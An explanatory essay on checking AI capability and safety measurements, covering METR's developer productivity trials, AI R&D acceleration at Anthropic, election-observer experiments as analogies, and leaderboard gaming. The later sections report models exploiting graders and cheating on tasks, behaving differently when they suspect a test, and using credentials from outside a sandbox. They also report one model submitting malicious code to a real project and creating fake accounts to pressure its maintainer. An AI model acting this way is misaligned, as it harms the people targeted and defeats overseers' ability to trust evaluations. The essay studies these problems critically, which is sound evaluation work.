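A count of incidents would also need an estimate of how many the search misses. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four break-ins that were already known. This is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company already knew what those four looked like. A better test would be for outsiders to plant several dozen invented incidents of different kinds in the logs and count how many the search finds.

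## Field trials and workplace data as checks on capability scores

Nobody can look up how democratic a country really is, but researchers can at least check claims about an AI system's usefulness by giving it to people at work and measuring what changes. The result can serve as a criterion for testing a common interpretation of capability scores, that models with high scores on coding tests help people produce software faster.

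### Sixteen developers in early 2025

The best-known check of this kind is a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns a treatment by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in whether they received it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

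The developers took 19% longer to finish the tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The evidence that AI slowed developers down was weaker than the result's fame suggests. METR's interval for the change in task time runs from 2% to 39% longer. Assuming this is the usual 95% interval, a result this extreme would occur about 3% of the time if AI had no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and psychology, sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.5%. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect was much stronger, because the 20% time saving they estimated lies far outside the interval.

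At the time, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, but they did not speed up these developers. These results can both be right, because METR's test tasks require no prior knowledge of a project, whereas the developers knew their projects very well and had to meet those projects' standards. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that code written by AI agents for tasks from the trial often passed automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark that uses only automated tests would count much of that code as a success.

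### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that with AI the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the design required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI and many no longer wanted to.

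Some developers declined to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others left tasks unfinished when these were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. The first trial had a milder version of the problem. One participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* not submitting large open-ended tasks, or tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

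Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The overall saving is 21.5%, but if the developer holds back those 30, the trial will measure 5%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because only tasks entered in the trial are randomised. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explored how much holding back tasks could affect the result. Using values deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, its estimate was 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole.

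METR's view that its estimates are too low depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial casts some doubt on this because its participants were wrong about the average effect. They could still have been right about which tasks benefit more, so METR's view is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

Time also became harder to measure. If an agent works on a task for 50 minutes while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task's duration can be counted as the full hour a customer waits or the 10 minutes of the developer's work that the employer pays for.

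METR now calls this trial method "unreliable" and is considering several others, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would partly solve the problem of task selection, but it would drive away even more people who refuse to work without AI and estimate the effect less precisely. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules.

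### From code to downloads

Researchers can use workplace records without asking anyone to give up AI, but they have to decide which output to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

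Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect beyond coding, to software releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The table also includes a figure for the second quarter of 2026 from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

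| Measure | Change with AI | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic | Eightfold | How much code do people and AI write? |
| Coding activity | Up to 180% more | How much more work goes into the code? |
| Pull requests per developer at one firm | Doubled | How many changes do developers submit? |
| Share of changes reversed at that firm | No rise | Do more of the changes turn out to be mistakes? |
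| Releases | 30% more | How much more often do users get new software? |
| Downloads | Did not rise to match | Do people want what the programmers release? |

These results are consistent with one another because programmers do more than write code. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while planning, review and testing take as long as before. The work on a release would shrink to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, and the number of releases would rise by 30%. A benchmark could therefore measure a model's coding ability accurately and still be a poor guide to how much software gets finished.

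Every measure in the table can also mislead. Anthropic warns that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Developers who have to double their pull requests can split one large change into two small ones. The steady share of reversed changes is reassuring about quality, but it also means the number of reversals roughly doubled. Downloads depend on the number of users and how much time they have. If twice as many good programs compete for the same users, the average program may be downloaded half as often.

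The right criterion depends on the claim. Code changes that pass review are a suitable check on whether a coding benchmark measures coding. Releases, or preferably sales, are a better check on what AI adds to the economy.

### Metrics for automated AI research

Output measures also matter for measuring how far AI has automated AI research, an indicator much closer to risk. Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave people less able to check what AI systems are doing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks are a poor guide to this automation because they mostly test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas.

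Chan and colleagues propose metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The metrics include the number of researchers, how companies divide their computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and what permissions AI systems have. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They think no single metric is enough and recommend reporting some of the more sensitive ones to governments confidentially.

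**Staff surveys** are among the easiest of these metrics to collect. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence such as METR's own tests of the model.

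Respondents may also interpret the same question differently. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a reported fourfold gain in productivity. Read strictly, this would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thinks this is very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of writing code.

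The speedup from AI can differ greatly from the value it adds, so METR (2026) asks about the two separately in its survey. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a chart tool in one hour rather than ten, a tenfold speedup. If the tool is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the researcher would not have built it without AI, and the gain is one hour rather than nine.

Researchers' use of time seems more objective because software can record it, but this metric can miss large changes in how much of the work AI does. If coding becomes four times as fast and researchers respond by trying four times as many ideas, they will spend as many hours on coding as before, even though AI has taken over most of the work. Time-use data are more useful for tracking oversight. If the volume of code doubles while the hours spent on review stay the same, each change gets half as much attention, though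 the hours don't measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

**The capital share** is the part of research spending that goes to things like computing power rather than to people. It should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it can also change for other reasons. A company that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff has a capital share of 60%. If the price of chips doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 75%. If AI makes the best researchers more valuable and total spending on staff doubles, the share falls to 43%, even though the researchers use AI more. Breaking down computing spending by use could help separate AI systems that do research from ordinary training runs.

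Chan and colleagues suggest combining the metrics, which would correct some of these errors. A rise in chip prices would change the capital share but not how researchers spend their day. If both metrics indicated more automation, a price change alone could not explain both results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR measured the speed of AI research from inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Over eleven weeks, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague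 without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has been roughly twice as fast as progress between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 to 3 times as fast is also plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The part outsiders can follow best is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. The result therefore depends on how the scale is spaced, and the data provide little basis for choosing one spacing over another.

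When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR used the other sources mainly to test explanations for the speedup. It was confident from the training compute data that faster growth in compute was not the reason. In the interviews, one researcher said that AI had made it practical to try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that other causes played a large role in late 2025 but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

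Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a twofold speedup of AI progress and a roughly tenfold speedup of researchers could both be true. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, researchers must work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of about 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

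This is a form of nomological validation, but the theory is so flexible that its match with the polls is weak evidence. If researchers contributed two-thirds and computing power one-third, researchers would need to work only 3 to 5 times as fast for methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. With the shares reversed, they would need to work 8 to 27 times as fast. Almost any answer from the staff would have fit some reasonable version of the theory.

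### What the redactions hide

METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take both this finding and the 80% attributed to AI on trust.

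Outsiders have tried to test the rest of the assessment with the available evidence. A post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after the assessment came out notes that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Public scores show no such change for Anthropic's models until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason, only later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched the data quite well.

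The difference between these explanations matters because a one-off gain would not recur, while a speedup caused by AI could grow as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out a jump with no change in the rate of progress. That seems right, but it doesn't establish why the rate changed. METR may have evidence of the cause, but if so, it is redacted. Critics of V-Dem could download every expert's ratings and run their own tests. Since outsiders can't do that with redacted evidence, the best substitute would be for a second organisation to get the same access as METR and repeat the analysis in confidence.

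The exact figure matters because, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

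No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule that applies only once a company is sure it has passed the threshold will therefore take effect much later than one that applies as soon as the company can't rule out having passed it. A safety policy needs to specify which rule it uses.

### What trials of current models cannot show

The 2026 guidelines for AI trials advise researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one particular combination of people, tasks and AI system. METR's first trial involved experts on projects they knew well, so a beginner or someone starting a new project might have had a very different result. The second trial probably missed the most enthusiastic AI users, who most resemble the staff of an AI company. The guidelines also warn that participants may use AI when they aren't supposed to, which researchers can monitor, and that a company may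 update its model halfway through a study, which researchers can avoid by fixing the version.

Trials also take months to run and report. METR started its second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months, so by the time results are published they describe models much weaker than those in use. Repeated trials could show how the benefit of AI grows as benchmark scores rise, but METR's two trials differed in their participants, pay and tools, and two trials would be too few to establish a relationship even if they had been comparable.

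Rare harms are the hardest to study with field trials. If break-ins were as common in ordinary work as in the first cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic searched, about 2 in 100,000, a trial of 800 tasks, all done with AI, would have less than a 2% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 141,000 tasks. The number needed could be far higher, because most programming tasks give a model less opportunity to attack anyone than a hacking test does.

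## Experiments and audits where the measured party can react

Participants in METR's second trial distorted its result by holding back tasks, although they had nothing to gain from a high or low figure. A ruling party that wants observers to call its victory fair has a lot to gain, as does a company whose model competes for customers. If they know how they are being measured, they may be able to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The problem is worse with AI because both the developer and the model can react to a test.

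### Election observers in Armenia and Ghana

Election observers try both to deter fraud and to report how much occurs. If they deter it, they will see less fraud than happens elsewhere.

*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2011) measured the effect of election observers in Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The international mission assigned observers to polling stations almost at random, so the stations with and without observers should have had similar voters. According to the main result, as quoted by Good Authority, observers lowered the incumbent's average first-round share by about 6 percentage points where they were present. The incumbent missed an outright win by only 0.52 points, so the observers may have caused the run-off if the observed stations had more than about 9% of the voters.

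That calculation assumes that no fraud moved between stations. Suppose officials planned 100 fake votes at each of two stations, but moved 50 from one to the other because an observer was present. The stations would then differ by 100 fake votes, although the observer had prevented none. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* adds that the gap in Armenia could be an indirect effect of the observers' presence rather than a sign of fraud. For example, voters might have felt safer choosing the opposition.

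Ichino and Schündeln designed the experiment in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* to detect fraud that moves from one place to another. They studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election because a party that wants to add fake votes first needs extra names on the register. The Electoral Commission had expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million, and the winning presidential candidate's margin was fewer than 50,000 votes.

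They sorted constituencies by how close the previous election had been, then randomly chose 13 to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly picked about a quarter of the electoral areas for unannounced visits. The outcome was the official growth in registered voters since 2004, which averaged 26% across all 868 areas. The table shows how much lower the growth was than in constituencies without observers.

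| Electoral area | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 |
| Observed, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 |
| Not observed, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 |
| Not observed, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 |

An observer lowered registration growth in the area visited by 3.5 points, but each observed area within 5 km of an area raised growth there by 2.7 points. This is probably because party agents, who often drove supporters to register, took some of them to the next registration centre instead. Stricter officials are unlikely to explain the pattern, because officials asked for identification about as often with observers (60%) as without (56%), and strictness in one area would not raise registration in neighbouring areas. The drop of 4.1 points across whole constituencies is less certain (*p* = 0.086).

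Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. That is less than 1% of the roughly 580,000 voters on the register there in 2004, so the overall effect was much smaller than in the places observers saw. A simple comparison that ignored neighbouring areas would have shown no significant effect.

The experiment could detect displacement because the official register covered every area, whereas the observers' checklists covered only the places they had visited. Many cross-national measures of fraud rely on observers' reports, and Ichino and Schündeln warn that these may understate fraud even in countries whose elections look clean. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* adds that verdicts of "free or fair" rest largely on anecdotal evidence. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* describes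 a similar experiment during Ghana's 2012 election, in which researchers assigned 1,000 observers and also varied how densely they covered a constituency.

Manipulation can also change form. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno studied 144 countries from 1990 to 2007 and found that high-quality election monitoring tended to worsen the rule of law, public administration and media freedom. They argue that leaders who can no longer stuff ballot boxes turn to controlling courts and the press. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Ghana because nobody assigned monitors to countries at random. But it fits Little and Meng's suggestion that leaders have adopted subtler methods, so an index based on election day could rise while democracy declined.

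### Developers who choose what to publish

AI companies can privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. The audit found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

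Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this error, but not the advantage of having more of the site's data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In an experiment, training a model on such data more than doubled its win rate on a test with similar questions.

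LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any company could test private versions, and that doing so helps developers find out what people like. This defence is fair if the score is meant to measure how much the site's users like a model's answers, but weaker if the ranking is meant to measure general capability. LMArena did criticise Meta for not making it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 that came second in the ranking was a special one, optimised for users' votes.

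Developers can also train towards a test without seeing its questions. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published a short description of each HCAST task. In 2025 the best models' time horizons grew from about one hour to several, and the original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems. A company could write or buy similar problems and train its models on them. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

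This shows that the test was easy to train for, but it doesn't show that anyone did so. Companies want to sell models that can do machine learning and find security flaws, so they would train on such problems even if METR did not exist. Their models may then actually be better at this work, in which case the score is misleading only as a guide to other work. Barry's recalculation without the public tasks can't detect the effect of training on similar problems, since it removes only tasks that developers could have seen in full.

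### Successes that exploit the grader

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting a fault in the program that marks its answers. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST tasks and 30.4% of its attempts at RE-Bench problems. One likely reason for the difference is that on RE-Bench the model could see exactly how the program calculated its score.

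More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of the assessment, reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a grader counted all of these as successes, cheating would account for 8 percentage points of a 50% success rate.

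Evaluators can read the transcripts and mark attempts to cheat as failures, but they will miss some, and the share they miss may differ between models. A capability score should therefore come with the number of apparent successes that the evaluators rejected and an estimate of how many they missed. The rejected attempts also matter because a model that often cheats on tests may be less trustworthy at work, even if its corrected score is high.

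### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, where a model might act better than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

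cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal workings. Another model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

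Both figures can be right, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. The 96% includes every case in which the model considered this, while the 43% covers only cases in which doing so seems to have affected its behaviour. Neither figure gives the direction or size of that effect, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating it.

Evaluators also need to compare how often a model suspects a test during evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. If it suspected a test in 96% of evaluations and 95% of real tasks, the evaluations could still represent its normal behaviour quite well, but they could be very misleading if the rate in real tasks were only 5%.

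Measuring models' awareness of tests may also become harder. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore mention tests less often without being less aware of them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

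### What a falling rate can mean

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The fall could mean that training made the newer models more careful, or that they recognised the test more often.

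The measured rate is an average over scenarios in which the model suspects a test and scenarios in which it doesn't:

measured rate = *s* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when not suspicious),

where *s* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. If a suspicious model never left the sandbox, all of the 3.1% would come from the remaining scenarios. The table shows how high the rate in those scenarios would then be.

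| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is an extreme case, not an estimate. The 96% comes from a different test and a pre-release version, and most models that consider the possibility of a test probably still misbehave sometimes. But the row shows that if nearly all scenarios look like tests and suspicion strongly affects behaviour, a measured rate of 3.1% puts almost no limit on the rate in ordinary use.

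Awareness alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% only if the share of scenarios without suspicion had shrunk to about a thirteenth of its earlier value, for example from 52% to 4%. In Anthropic's audits, the share of transcripts in which awareness did not clearly influence a choice fell only from 65% for Mythos 5.1 to 57% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 had less awareness than Mythos 5.2 by this measure but almost the same sandbox rate. Both comparisons favour the explanation that training improved the models, though the audits and the sandbox tests use different scenarios.

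A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in which the model went beyond the scope of a British cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In simulated repetitions, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

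Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that adopts a belief on poor grounds in a test could also do so in real work. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since it may have behaved well only because of that suspicion.

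Anthropic and UK AISI both had close access to the models, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of those they tested after the incident. However, they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Reporting the sandbox rate separately for scenarios with and without signs that the model recognised the evaluation would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Randomly assigning how realistic each scenario looks would provide stronger evidence, much as random assignment did in Ghana.

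### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

A low rate of bad behaviour is only one part of a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, and monitoring that may stop harmful actions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

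Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, so that reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

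A good result is less reassuring the more likely a dangerous model would be to get it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and 99% of safe models pass the company's tests. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If they catch only 10%, a pass lowers it to about 9%. Readers therefore need evidence about the detection rate as well as the test result.

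METR had raised a similar doubt in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that similar cases remained undiscovered. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. According to the commentary, the report also discloses a detection failure in another area, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that detect misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

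The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not investigate how often the methods fail. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. A company that used such a right could create the same bias as one that published only its best test scores. Anthropic removed nothing, and the review's conclusions are critical enough to suggest that the veto had little influence on them.

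### When a score follows a real change in ability

A change in a score is easier to interpret when someone has deliberately changed the ability it is meant to measure. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%.

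The score fell, as it should have if the test measures hacking ability and the removed material matters for that ability. Removing the material cancelled 17% of the improvement over the predecessor when measured in percentage points, and 27% when measured in log-odds. Most of the improvement remained on either scale, so much of the model's hacking ability probably comes from more general skills, such as programming.

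The evidence would be stronger if scores on unrelated tests had stayed the same, since a general loss of capability would also lower the hacking score. Training material about cyberattacks may also resemble the test questions, so part of the fall could come from less familiarity with this kind of test. A second hacking test in a different format could help distinguish lower familiarity from a loss of ability. Moonshot has released the model's weights, so other researchers can run such tests without relying on the company.

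Moonshot made a specific change, and there is a clear reason why it should lower the score. In the sandbox results, by contrast, Anthropic had changed many things between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and awareness of tests may have changed with them.

### Keeping tests secret without hiding the evidence

Keeping test questions private makes it harder to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read the prompts to show that many "harmful" ones were harmless. Testers could publish a random sample of questions and keep the rest private. If outsiders found faults in 5 of 50 published questions, they could estimate that between about 3% and 22% of the whole set was faulty. Comparing a model's scores on the published and private questions would also test for contamination, since a random split should leave the two sets equally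 difficult.

Who can see the private questions also matters. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some problems to check the results on them.

Replacing questions regularly limits how long anyone can train for them, but to keep scores comparable, testers then have to rerun older models on each new version before those models become unavailable. Preferably, they would use models whose developers have not trained for the old version.

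Unannounced checks can prevent a company from supplying a special version of its model. An evaluator could buy access through an ordinary account and test the product that customers receive. This would have revealed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4. However, the model may still detect signs of a test in the task itself.

Records of ordinary use avoid that problem because they contain real tasks. They are the closest AI equivalent to Ghana's voter register, which covered the areas that observers never visited. METR (2026) based some of its confidence about Opus 4.6 on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. This is useful evidence about common failures, but not about behaviour that nobody would notice. A company can search its records for such behaviour, as Anthropic did for break-ins. Outsiders can't freely repeat the search because the records contain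 customers' private data.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the investigators did a good job. Cotra also points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If only the company and its chosen evaluator can see the tests, few people can find out.

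In Ghana, the parties did not know beforehand where observers would go, but Ichino and Schündeln later published their data for anyone to reanalyse. AI evaluators could similarly keep a test secret while it is in use and publish the questions, transcripts and scoring rules when they retire it. They would have to pay for a new test each time, and some material, such as detailed hacking tasks, might still be too dangerous to publish. For that material, as for METR's redacted evidence, the best substitute for publication is a second evaluator with full access.
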